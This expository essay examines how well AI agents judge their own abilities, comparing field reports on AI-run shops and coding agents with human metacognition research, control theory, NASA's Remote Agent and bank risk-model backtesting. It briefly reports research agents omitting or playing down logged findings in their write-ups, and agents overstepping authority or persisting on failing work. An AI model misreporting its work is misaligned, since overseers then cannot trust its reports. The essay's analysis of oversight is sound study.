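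The agents dropped some plans only when people objected. They were about to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price when a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed down when someone told it that it had no authority to employ people. A person had to handle every purchase, which limited the damage such misjudgements could do.

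Andon Labs gave its next agent more freedom. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The company gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted soon after the shop opened in April that it would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report, says the shop had not made a profit after four months and was down $62,000.

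Luna also estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If that figure means sales, it looks too low. At a 50% gross margin, $500 in daily sales would leave $250, which would cover the rent but no wages.

Luna sometimes misjudged itself, as when it offered to pay an employee through a Venmo account it did not have. At other times it failed to weigh one goal against another. It approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, then found an employee at the last minute. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so their wages do not depend on Luna's judgement.

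The company also put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about a month the agent had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

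Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in its context window. If so, it knew little about its own memory. An agent that expected to forget would check a stock list before ordering, and a harness could require this check.

The losses alone are weak evidence of bad management. New shops often lose money, the café's early spending included set-up costs, and nobody ran matching businesses with human managers for comparison. Andon Labs sets up these experiments partly to find weaknesses, and odd mistakes make better news stories than competent work. Luna's profit forecast is more informative because it was specific and proved wrong, though it is only one forecast.

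### What observation adds to tests, and what it lacks

Records of real work can cover far more cases than a test. If reviewers found no instance of a certain harm in 500,000 comparable sessions, the rule of three would put its rate below about 6 in a million. A test with 1,000 clean runs could only show that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000. In a large sample, even a small percentage can represent many actions. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Some of these may have been simulated, because the company often could not tell from its records whether an action was real.

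Observation can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. A test of one isolated agent could not have shown hundreds of agents dividing up an attack, users changing their supervision as they gain experience, or staff persuading a shopkeeper to give them discounts.

In a test, though, the designer can know the right answer. The Salesforce researchers knew which tasks were blocked because they had blocked them. When a working agent abandons a job, its owner usually can't tell whether it could have finished. Tests also let researchers repeat a task with one thing changed, which is how OpenAI measured the effect of its harness. Public incidents can't be used to estimate a normal failure rate, because people investigate them when something has gone wrong.

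The two kinds of evidence can also appear to conflict when they measure different things. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle, but it cautions that the five-hour figure measures a person's working time and the 42-minute figure measures the agent's. An agent may also need more supervision at work than in a test where mistakes have no consequences.

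Owners can keep records that better test whether an agent asks questions when it should. The web shop's engineer could note whether each answer to the coding agent's questions changed what the agent did, and review a random sample of jobs where it asked nothing. The first record would show how many questions were unnecessary, and the second how often the agent should have asked but didn't. If the engineer reviewed only the jobs that customers complained about, they would miss mistakes that nobody had noticed.

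## Studies of self-monitoring and self-regulation in people

Whether an agent asks for help at the right moment depends on how well it judges its own work and on whether that judgement changes what it does. Psychologists have measured both in people for decades, and many of their experiments would also work on agents.

### Whether a judgement changes what people do

In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words, rate how likely they are to remember each pair, and choose which pairs to study again. They tend to choose the pairs they rated low. This doesn't prove that the ratings guide the choices, because a pair's difficulty might cause both the low rating and the choice to study it again.

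Metcalfe and Finn (2008) tested whether people's judgements of their learning affect what they choose to study. To make those judgements inaccurate, they showed some word pairs three times in the first round and once in the second, and other pairs once and then three times. After the second round, people remembered both sets equally well, but they rated the first set as better learned and chose to restudy the second set more often. When people made their ratings after a delay, the differences in ratings and choices both disappeared. Metcalfe (2009), in *Metacognitive Judgments and Control of Study*, argues from such evidence that people's judgements of their learning affect how they study.

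People's ratings of their own learning are only loosely linked to what they restudy, because they don't have to act on those ratings. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* gives the example of someone who rates 40 of 60 items as poorly learned but is reluctant to restudy all 40, perhaps to save effort. Asking for a rating can also change what people do next. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* describes an experiment in which people who had to rate their learning of unrelated word pairs remembered the pairs less well and chose to restudy more of them.

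The same could happen in an agent. The work-contract experiment found that models' choices fitted their stated chances of success, but couldn't show that the estimates guided the choices. Researchers could use Metcalfe and Finn's method by giving two copies of an agent equally good records, one with its successes early and the other with them late. If the copies stated different chances of success and also made different choices, the estimates would probably be guiding the choices. Researchers can also copy an agent halfway through a job and ask only one of the copies for a rating, a comparison that psychologists can't make with a single person.

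### What people base their judgements on

People infer how well they know something from signs such as how easily it comes to mind. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2013) compare this self-judgement to a speedometer, which calculates a car's speed from how fast its wheels turn. The signs are often useful, but they misled people in several of the experiments that Bjork and colleagues review.

| What changed | Effect on people's confidence | Effect on their performance |
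|---|---|---|
| Words appeared in larger type | Higher | None |
| People would get more chances to study | Almost none | Better |
| The answer to a trivia question came quickly | Higher | Less likely to recall the answer later on a blank sheet |
| Paintings by one artist came together, not mixed with others | Most thought this worked better | Worse at recognising the artist's other paintings |
| The test was a year away, not immediate | None, unless someone drew attention to forgetting | Much worse |

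People predicted their later recall most reliably by trying to remember. When they rated a word pair some time after studying it, with only the first word in view, their ratings had a correlation above 0.9 with later recall, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was below 0.6 when they rated the pair immediately or with both words in view. Bjork and colleagues note that trying to remember may itself strengthen the memory, which would make the ratings look more accurate than they are.

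A reviewing agent that trusts a patch because it looks tidy may be making a similar mistake, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same. Running the patch against a test that the agent did not write would check its judgment, much as trying to remember something checks whether a person has learned it.

A person's memory fades gradually, whereas a language model either has a document in its context or doesn't. The café agent that kept reordering supplies may have failed to allow for what it would lose between sessions, as people can fail to allow for forgetting. Its owner could have fixed this by having the harness list exactly what the next session would contain, but nobody can tell a student exactly what they will remember.

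### Students who stop studying too early

In Dunlosky and Rawson (2012), college students practised typing definitions of technical terms from memory and judged how much of each answer was correct. They stopped practising a definition once they had judged it correct three times. On a final test two days later, the more overconfident students remembered less.

Weaker students might simply be more overconfident and more forgetful. In a second study, Dunlosky and Rawson therefore helped some students judge their answers by showing them the ideas that a correct definition should contain. These students became less overconfident and remembered more. Kenney and Bailey (2021) describe the same mechanism in the classroom, where overconfident students stop studying too soon and so learn less.

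*Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* reports that people who judge learning more accurately tend to do better on later tests of fairly complex material, but that monitoring improves memory only when further study can bring a substantial gain. Feedback may not correct poor judgements. In *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback*, biology students continued to misjudge their performance even after practice tests had shown them how they were doing.

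An agent can make the students' mistake by closing a ticket too soon. The AI reviewers that accepted between 40% and 93% of wrong code would let many bad patches through. The student experiment suggests giving such a reviewer somebody else's list of what a correct patch must do. Telling reviewers to look for bugs, a weaker version of this, reduced overconfidence but did not clearly improve their ability to tell correct code from wrong code. Even a perfect reviewer would add little if the agent had nobody to ask and its second patch failed as often as its first.

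### Whether doctors know their limits

Even trained and experienced professionals can be poor judges of their own competence. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam, a simulated patient or a review of medical records. The studies contained 20 comparisons. In seven, doctors who rated themselves higher also did better. In the other 13, there was little or no relationship, or doctors who rated themselves higher did worse.

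In one study, American trainees' ratings of their ability to appraise a research article had a correlation of only 0.15 with their scores. In another, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine, then tried to explain them to an interviewer. Their explanations were usually worse than their ratings implied, and never better. Doctors who thought they were better than others at detecting patients' hidden emotions were worse at it. But patients gave better reports of doctors who rated their own language and cultural skills highly.

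The tally of 13 to 7 is a crude summary. The studies measured such different things that Davis and colleagues could not combine the results statistically. Many were small, so "little relationship" sometimes means that the study could not have detected a moderate one. Few used matching scales for the doctor and the assessor. Several found that the least skilled doctors judged themselves least accurately, but part of this pattern is expected from the scoring alone, because someone who scores near the bottom has more room to overestimate than to underestimate.

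Agents show a similar pattern. In the terminal tasks, the strongest of three models was the least overconfident, though the same arithmetic may partly explain this.

Davis and colleagues recommend relying more on external assessment, which is much easier with agents than with doctors. Researchers gave those three models the same task 32 times with no memory of earlier attempts, which no hospital could do with a doctor and a patient. But copying an agent also copies its blind spots, so they affect every shop that uses it, while a doctor's blind spots harm that doctor's patients.

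### Drivers whose ability declines

Older drivers have to judge an ability that may be getting worse. If they judged it well, the weakest drivers would drive less at night or in the rain, and regulators could largely let them decide when to drive. Baldock and colleagues (2006) asked older Australian drivers which difficult situations they avoided, then tested them on the road. Worse drivers avoided a few situations more often, but overall avoidance was only weakly related to how well people drove.

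Freund and colleagues (2005) studied drivers aged 65 or over whom others had referred for assessment. Those who thought they drove at least a little better than other people their age were about four times as likely to drive unsafely in a simulator. The referrals may exaggerate this result, since confident drivers who drive well are less likely to be referred.

An agent's ability can decline too, for example when its owner changes the harness or trains it on new work. In the closest test so far, models that learned only to say "solve" or "delegate" came to describe abilities they had lost. Some of people's reasons for overlooking a decline, such as pride or needing to drive because they live far from a bus stop, don't apply to agents. But an agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may also be reluctant to hand work over.

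An owner can detect an agent's decline without the agent's help, by rerunning the same tests, and can then restore the old version. Nobody can restore a driver's earlier eyesight in this way, although the driver's licence can be restricted.

### Forecasting one's own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55 or 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 49 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

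This tendency to expect one's own work to go faster than similar work did before is called the planning fallacy. People whom the researchers asked to think aloud while predicting mostly described how the coming work would go and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken them. They also explained away earlier delays as one-off bad luck. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to recall similar tasks and connect them explicitly to the new one. It was also absent when people predicted how long somebody else would take. These observers relied more on past experience and tended to overestimate the time.

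The remedy for the planning fallacy is to base forecasts on the record of similar projects. Daniel Kahneman, who named the fallacy with Amos Tversky, described a team that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years. When asked, one member recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished in eight years. In 2004, Bent Flyvbjerg's guidance for British transport planners used such records to calculate how much to add to cost estimates. A rail project needed 40% more than its estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% more for an 80% chance.

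Agents, too, underestimate their token use, and researchers have tested whether past runs can be used to predict it. For GPT-5.4's coding runs, the median of past runs predicted the remaining token use almost as well as the agent did, and a program trained on past runs predicted it much better. The web shop's engineer could apply Flyvbjerg's rule by setting a token budget that four in five similar repairs had stayed below.

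The cause may still be different in agents. People are less optimistic about others' work than about their own, but when a second copy of a model judged the first copy's chances of success before the work began, it was heavily overconfident. That experiment measured success rather than time, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an owner can't remove the bias simply by asking another copy. An agent can also have a far better record of past work than, say, a student who writes only one thesis, because its owner can run the same repair 30 times on a test machine and see the range of resources it uses.

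### Dropping a hopeless goal

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier describe the pursuit of goals as a feedback loop. A person compares the present state with the goal and acts to reduce the difference. A second loop tracks how fast the difference is shrinking. If progress is slower than expected, the person feels bad and stops to reconsider the chance of success. They then try harder if they still expect to succeed, and give up otherwise.

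On this account, someone can hold on to a hopeless goal because they misjudge their progress or expect too much from further effort. Experiments on escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action, suggest that people also persist to defend their own decisions. Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive who divides research money between a company's divisions. Some students chose which division to fund, learned that it had done badly, and then gave it about $13 million of a further $20 million. Students who had inherited the bad choice from someone else gave the failing division between $9 million and $10 million.

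Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found a similar pattern in 132 Californian banks over nine years. Banks whose senior managers had recently changed were more likely to write off bad loans. This may be because new managers had no past decisions to defend, but struggling banks might also replace their managers and write off bad loans at the same time.

*Getting Out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) repeated Staw's investment task with language models. A model deciding alone seldom escalated, but two models that had to agree as equals almost always did. Staw's experiment is famous, so the single model may have recognised the task and given the known right answer. However, agents carrying out tasks do keep going when they shouldn't. In the budget experiments, models still usually judged success possible well into runs that failed.

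An agent may persist simply because its record is full of earlier attempts, rather than out of pride. In the trading simulation, a longer earlier phase no longer led to more drift once researchers emptied the record. An owner can therefore let a fresh copy decide whether to continue, much as a bank replaces its managers, but more cheaply. The copy should see the goal, the present state and the money spent, but not the arguments for the original plan. It would also need to know which approaches had already failed, or it might try them again.

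Giving up unattainable goals can be good for people. The psychologist Carsten Wrosch uses a questionnaire to measure how easily people let go of such goals and how readily they take up new ones. Miller and Wrosch (2007) followed 90 teenage girls for a year and found that inflammation, measured in the blood, rose in those who found it hard to let go but not in those who found it easier. An agent gets no such benefit from giving up and gains only the resources it saves. The questionnaire covers what people do once they have to abandon a goal, so it doesn't measure how well they recognise that a goal is out of reach, which is much of the problem for the coding agent that can't reproduce the double charge.

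### When overconfidence pays

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler (2011) built a model in which evolution can favor overconfidence. Two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger takes the resource. Each makes a claim if it believes it is the stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly. Overconfident individuals do best when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

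Suppose the resource is worth 100, a fight costs each side 30, a weak contestant wins 30% of its fights, and its rival claims the resource half the time. If the weak contestant judges itself correctly, it stays out and gets nothing. If it wrongly thinks it is stronger, it claims the resource. It then gets 100 if the rival stays out and breaks even on average if they fight, so its overall average is 50. If a fight costs 150 instead, a contestant that makes the same mistake loses 10 on average.

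In this example, the gain comes from being bold and doesn't require a false belief. A contestant that knew it was weak, but also knew how often rivals back down, would work out that claiming was worth 50 and would also claim. Overconfidence helps because the individuals in the model compare only strengths. An agent can calculate the expected payoff instead, so it doesn't need to deceive itself.

The model could still apply where agents compete for work. An agent that overstates its chances might win a contract from an honest rival and leave the customer to pay for the failure. The work-contract experiment had no rival bidders, so it did not test this.

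Some other evidence that overconfidence helps has not held up. Earlier studies found that highly overconfident children did better than less overconfident ones as a memory task went on. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* found the same pattern in 30 children aged six to eight, then used a simulation and an experiment to trace it to how researchers had grouped the children. A child who happens to do badly in the first round looks overconfident, and will probably do better in the next round whatever the child believes.

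An owner could make this mistake with agents. Suppose 100 identical agents each solve 60% of tasks in the long run, and all predict 80%. On a test of ten tasks, some will solve only four and appear 40 points overconfident. If the owner retrains those agents and tests them again, they will solve six on average even if the retraining did nothing.

### People and language models on the same questions

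*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with ChatGPT, Gemini (at first called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Its five studies covered predictions of American football games and Oscar winners, a Pictionary-style drawing game, trivia, and questions about life at a university. People and models judged the accuracy of their own answers about equally well, with the models slightly ahead, and both tended to be overconfident.

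After a task, people usually took account of how it had gone when they estimated their performance, but ChatGPT and Gemini often did not. In a drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches. It recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised about 14.

All of these models are now old, and not every older model failed this way. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, became more selective during the work-contract experiment. The tasks were also short questions, and a person has a lifetime of experience of getting such questions wrong, while a chatbot has only the current conversation. An owner can make up for that by having the harness put the agent's past results in its prompt, but should check that the agent's estimates change as a result.

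### The case for metacognition in AI

Psychologist Samuel Johnson (University of Waterloo), Karimi and colleagues argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that AI systems most need to improve at managing their own reasoning. They start from problems that have no calculable best answer, because the values conflict, the probabilities are unknown or the situation is new. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal methods. These often conflict, so people also need ways to look for missing information, choose between methods, and check whether the result makes sense. One of their examples is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

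They expect three safety benefits. Well-calibrated confidence would let a system concentrate on the most likely risks, a suitable self-model would help it anticipate failures, and constant monitoring would help it recognise dangerous moments. They also think calibration tests are too narrow, because the tasks are well defined and have right answers. An engineer's vague request may have no right answer, and an agent that is perfectly calibrated about its patches may still not notice that the engineer and the accounts department want different things.

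They propose several designs, including:

- checkpoints at which the system stops to reassess, or seeks outside verification, when its confidence falls below a threshold learned from earlier data;
- a separate auditor, trained to find inconsistencies in the main system's reasoning;
- training that rewards an answer only when the system also chose the right way of thinking about the problem;
- idle periods in which the system goes back over earlier runs and updates its calibration.

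The article makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own, and experiments on agents give these designs mixed support. A checkpoint works only if low confidence indicates trouble, but when a second agent followed coding runs, its falling confidence predicted failure poorly. An auditor built on the same model as the worker may miss the same errors. Updating calibration from past runs has better support, since recalibration reliably corrects an average error when the new work resembles the old.

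Johnson and colleagues leave open whether a system could explain itself by looking inward. If people report on their own thinking by observing it, better introspection should make an AI system's explanations more faithful. But people may instead work out their reports afterwards from what they did, in which case the best we can expect is a useful reconstruction. The finding that people infer how well they know something, often wrongly, fits the second view better.

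Some of the human evidence complicates Johnson and colleagues' argument. If doctors often can't tell how competent they are, and older drivers don't reliably avoid what they do badly, then copying human metacognition would also copy these faults. Societies add outside checks to people's self-monitoring, such as examining doctors, testing drivers and having someone other than the person who approved a loan decide whether to write it off. The second half of Johnson and colleagues' proposal allows for such checks by treating AI systems as new members of society whom institutions must keep in check, as they do people.

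## Evidence from control engineering, spacecraft and banks

Nelson and Narens took from control theory the idea that a controller needs a model of whatever it controls. Two theorems support versions of this idea, but they prove less about self-knowledge than people often think. Experience with robots, spacecraft and banks is more informative because the machine or institution had to predict something about itself, and others could check the result.

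### What a regulator has to model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved what is now known as the good regulator theorem. In their account, a successful regulator responds to events in a system so that the outcome varies as little as possible. A regulator could be, for example, a heater with three settings and a sensor that detects the weather outside.

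| Weather | Heat the room loses | Setting that keeps the room steady |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 3 kW | High (3 kW) |
| Cool | 1 kW | Low (1 kW) |
| Warm | 0 kW | Off |

The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same event. If a regulator used the high setting on some freezing nights and the low setting on others, and the room ended up at two different temperatures, it could make the outcome more predictable by favouring the setting that led to the more common temperature, so it would not be one of the best. If both settings led to the same temperature, it could drop one and become simpler. The "model" is the rule that pairs each kind of weather with a setting.

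This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The rule predicts nothing and need not contain information about the system. In a cellar where the weather doesn't affect the temperature, the best regulator leaves the heater on one setting, and its "model" pairs every kind of weather with that setting. Success also means only that the outcome is constant, so a heater that always kept the room at 5°C would count as perfect. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that an equally good but needlessly complex regulator need not be a model. For example, a heater could choose at random between two identical heating elements.

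"Model" has a stronger sense in the internal model principle. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) proves the principle for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a more general version.

A thermostat illustrates this. If a room loses 50 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, keeping it at 20°C when it is 0°C outside takes 1,000 watts. A simple controller that supplies 500 watts for each degree the room is below 20°C will settle at about 18.2°C. The room can never reach 20°C, because the controller would supply no heat at that temperature. Supplying 5,000 watts per degree brings the room to 19.8°C, but reacting so strongly may make the temperature swing up and down.

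Engineers solve this by adding an integrator, which keeps increasing the heat while the room is too cold and holds it steady once the room is warm enough. The room then settles at exactly 20°C, even if the walls lose heat faster. The integrator's output stays the same when there is no error, so it is a model of something constant, like the weather in this example. If it grew steadily colder outside all night, the integrator would lag behind, and the controller would need a part that generates a steadily changing signal.

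The general reason is that a perfectly regulated system produces no errors for the controller to react to, so the controller can track a changing world only by generating the same pattern of change itself. This applies only to perfect regulation, which few agents need. Wonham writes that the principle represents "only a primitive 'intelligence'" and leaves learning and adaptation as open questions.

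Neither result shows that a regulator needs a model of itself. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the regulator models the system it regulates, and in Wonham's work it models the outside world. To apply the idea to a mind, Nelson and Narens had to divide the mind into two levels and treat one as the system that the other regulates. An owner can divide an agent in the same way, with the harness regulating the language model, but a very simple harness would satisfy the good regulator theorem. For example, a rule that stops work on a subgoal after twenty minutes would satisfy it, because the rule is a fixed response to the state of the work.

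The theorems also don't cover faults in the regulator's own parts. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the integrator will keep the reading at 20°C and the room at 18°C. To correct this, the controller would need information about itself.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that could learn about its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but its program did not know how its parts fitted together. It worked this out as follows:

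1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. The program generated 15 possible models of the body that could explain the recorded data.
3. It searched for a movement on which these models disagreed as much as possible, and the robot made that movement.
4. After 16 rounds, the program kept the most accurate model and used it in simulation to find a way of walking.

The engineers compared this method with two others that used the same number of movements but chose them at random. They ran each method 30 times on the intact robot, and 30 times after shortening a leg to 9.7 cm.

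| Method | Runs that found the right body plan | Average error in the length of the damaged leg |
|---|---|---|
| Movements chosen to separate the models | 13 of 30 | 2.2 cm |
| Random movements, with modelling after each one | 8 of 30 | 4.6 cm |
| Random movements, with modelling only at the end | 7 of 30 | 5.6 cm |

The difference in how often the methods found the right body plan could be due to chance, but the difference in the leg measurements is too large for that. The robot also used its best model to plan 30 ways of moving forward. When it tried them, it showed a clear tendency to move forward, though not exactly as predicted. Random movements showed no such tendency. After the lower part of one leg came off, the robot revised its model and found a new gait that still took it forward.

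For the walking tests, the engineers used the model from the most successful of the 30 runs. They picked the run in which the competing models agreed most closely, which the program could measure without knowing the robot's true shape. Fewer than half the runs found the right body plan, so a typical run would probably have led to worse walking. Across the 30 runs, disagreement between the models had a correlation of about 0.43 with their actual error, which made it a useful but rough warning that the models were wrong.

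A coding agent could choose its tests in a similar way. If it keeps failing to reproduce the double charge, it would learn little from trying again, because the attempt would probably fail whether the cause was a rare fault, an unsuitable test machine or the agent's own lack of skill. It would learn more by repeating the exact steps by which an engineer reproduced a different double charge. If that failed too, the test machine would be the likely cause.

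### A spacecraft that planned its own work

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent run parts of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, including its ion engine and camera. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how operators sent the program goals, such as firing the engine for at most 12 hours, instead of a list of timed commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried out the schedule, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone tracked the state of the hardware.

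Livingstone's model listed each part's possible states and what the sensors should show in each state. For example, a switch could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. Livingstone ruled out any combination of states that did not fit the readings. Its model included sensor faults, so it could conclude that a switch was working and its sensor was broken. The planner also had a small model of Remote Agent itself, which it used to set aside time for its next round of planning. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

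The team tested these models by feeding Remote Agent false readings. When the camera's switch seemed to be stuck on, Remote Agent tried several times to turn it off, then made a new plan that left the camera on. In another simulated fault, Livingstone detected that one of two thruster valves had stuck but could not identify which one, so it recommended a way of steering that would work in either case.

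On the second morning of the flight, operators noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the engine as planned. The plan had stopped because two parts of the executive were waiting for each other. This deadlock occurred only if they reached a certain point in the wrong order, which had never happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Livingstone could not help because its model described the spacecraft's hardware, not the timing of Remote Agent's own code.

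*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes a better way to find such faults. Early in development, researchers used a model checker, a program that systematically explores the possible orders of events in a simplified version of the software. The checker found five timing errors that the developers agreed they would not have found by testing.

Three days after the engine problem, Remote Agent made a different kind of mistake. It was wrong about the state of the engine because a message with an important reading got lost on its way from the flight software. This did no harm, and the team had known that lost messages could mislead Remote Agent. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented the error, but the team had considered this beyond the experiment's scope.

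JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), an announcement by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, called the experiment a success. That was fair, because the objectives were to demonstrate particular abilities, not to fly without a fault. The operators had also kept several limits that did not depend on Remote Agent's model of itself or the spacecraft:

- Operators or the spacecraft's separate fault protection software could shut Remote Agent down with a single command.
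- If Remote Agent did not fix a fault quickly enough, the fault protection software would shut it down and deal with the fault.
- The mission's managers allowed at most 12 hours of thrust, so that the spacecraft would stay on course for an asteroid.
- They refused to install a repair for the timing fault during the flight because it had not had enough testing. The team prepared a procedure to use if the fault came back.

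The refusal is understandable because any repair changes a system that people have already tested. Before the flight, a review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to Remote Agent for much the same reason. The board often preferred to leave a known fault in place and avoid the situations that would trigger it.

### How regulators test a bank's risk model

Banks must hold capital, money that can absorb their losses. Since the 1990s, regulators have let some banks use their own risk models to work out how much they need. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so it has a reason to underreport its risk.

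The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) set out an international test for models of trading risk. Every day, the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Every quarter, it counts how often it lost more than that over the last 250 trading days. A perfectly accurate model would produce 2.5 such days on average. The regulator places the count in a green, yellow or red zone and multiplies the bank's own measure of risk by a factor that depends on the count. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the version of the standard that took effect in 2023, keeps the same zones but calls the middle one amber. Its multipliers are lower because they apply to a different measure of risk.

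| Days with a loss above the forecast | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the 2023 version | Chance that an accurate model does at least this badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 100% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
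| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | Less than 0.1% |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the yellow zone could avoid the increase only by showing that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances. Regulators could also bar a bank from using a seriously flawed model.

The test often misses moderate errors. Suppose a bank's forecasts cover 97% of days instead of 99%. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it is understating its risk by about 19%, but it has a 13% chance of landing in the green zone. The multiplier alone is also too small to deter a large understatement. Under the 1996 rules, a bank that reported half its true risk and received the maximum multiplier would hold capital based on 0.5 × 4 = 2 times its true risk, compared with 3 times for an honest bank. Understating risk would therefore lower its capital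 requirement unless the regulator withdrew permission to use the model. A proper scoring rule would make an honest forecast the bank's best choice.

Two details of the test would be useful for AI agents. Banks compare each forecast with the actual result and with the gain or loss they would have had by keeping the previous day's investments. This helps separate a bad forecast from a bad decision made after it. Under the 2023 version, a day with a missing forecast or result counts as a failure, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out unfavourable days.

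### Loans that were riskier than banks reported

Banks also use their own models to estimate the chance that borrowers will default. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German loans and found that banks systematically understated this risk. Banks with more to gain from understating it did so more, a pattern that honest mistakes would not easily explain.

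*The limits of model-based regulation* compares loans that German banks made with and without their own risk models, which was possible because the banks introduced the models in stages. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and led to larger losses, but the regulatory measure of their risk was lower. An earlier version of the paper puts the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

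The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the regulator. If so, they monitored the risk well but misreported it. Epoch AI's two research agents similarly omitted or played down in their write-ups what they had recorded in their work logs.

A gap of one percentage point can matter a great deal. If a bank predicts that 2% of its loans will default and 3% do, it has 50% more defaults than it expected. Such a gap is also hard to detect. Even if defaults were independent, a regulator would need about 1,400 loans for a good chance of telling 3% from 2%, and would have to wait to see which borrowers defaulted. Trading forecasts are easier to check because the result arrives the next day, but other researchers have found banks understating their trading risk too.

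Banks need a regulator's approval to use such models, but approval evidently did not prevent the understatement. In *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn and colleagues report that banks have less leeway when they are more distant from their supervisors. The researchers favour simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that does not depend on the bank's estimate of its risk. The drawback is that such a ratio treats safe and risky loans alike, much as a fixed token budget treats easy and hard repairs alike.

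### What AI agents have in common with these cases

The table compares the three cases with today's AI agents. It lists banks' trading and lending separately because regulators can check them at very different speeds.

| Case | What it predicted about itself | Outside check | Reason to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | How its body would tilt | Tilt sensors, within moments | None |
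| Remote Agent | The state of the spacecraft and the time it needed for planning | Operators and separate fault protection | None |
| Bank's trading | A loss it should rarely exceed | The next day's result | Lower capital requirement |
| Bank's lending | How many borrowers would default | Defaults, often much later | Lower capital requirement |
| AI agent | Success, costs, behaviour and goals | Varies from an exact invoice to nothing | Depends on its training and use |

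The robot, Remote Agent and the banks all had narrow self-models that made measurable predictions. An AI agent's cost estimate is also narrow and measurable, and so is its estimate of success if there is a test it cannot alter. Its predictions about its behaviour and goals are much broader. Engineers could list the ways a switch might fail, but a coding agent that gets stuck might do too many things to list.

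Owners can copy some of the outside checks. For example, a harness can shut an agent down without its approval, as the fault protection on Deep Space 1 could. Such a shutdown might have prevented the Hugging Face attack if the monitoring tool's earlier alert had triggered it, but false alarms would also have stopped harmless tests.

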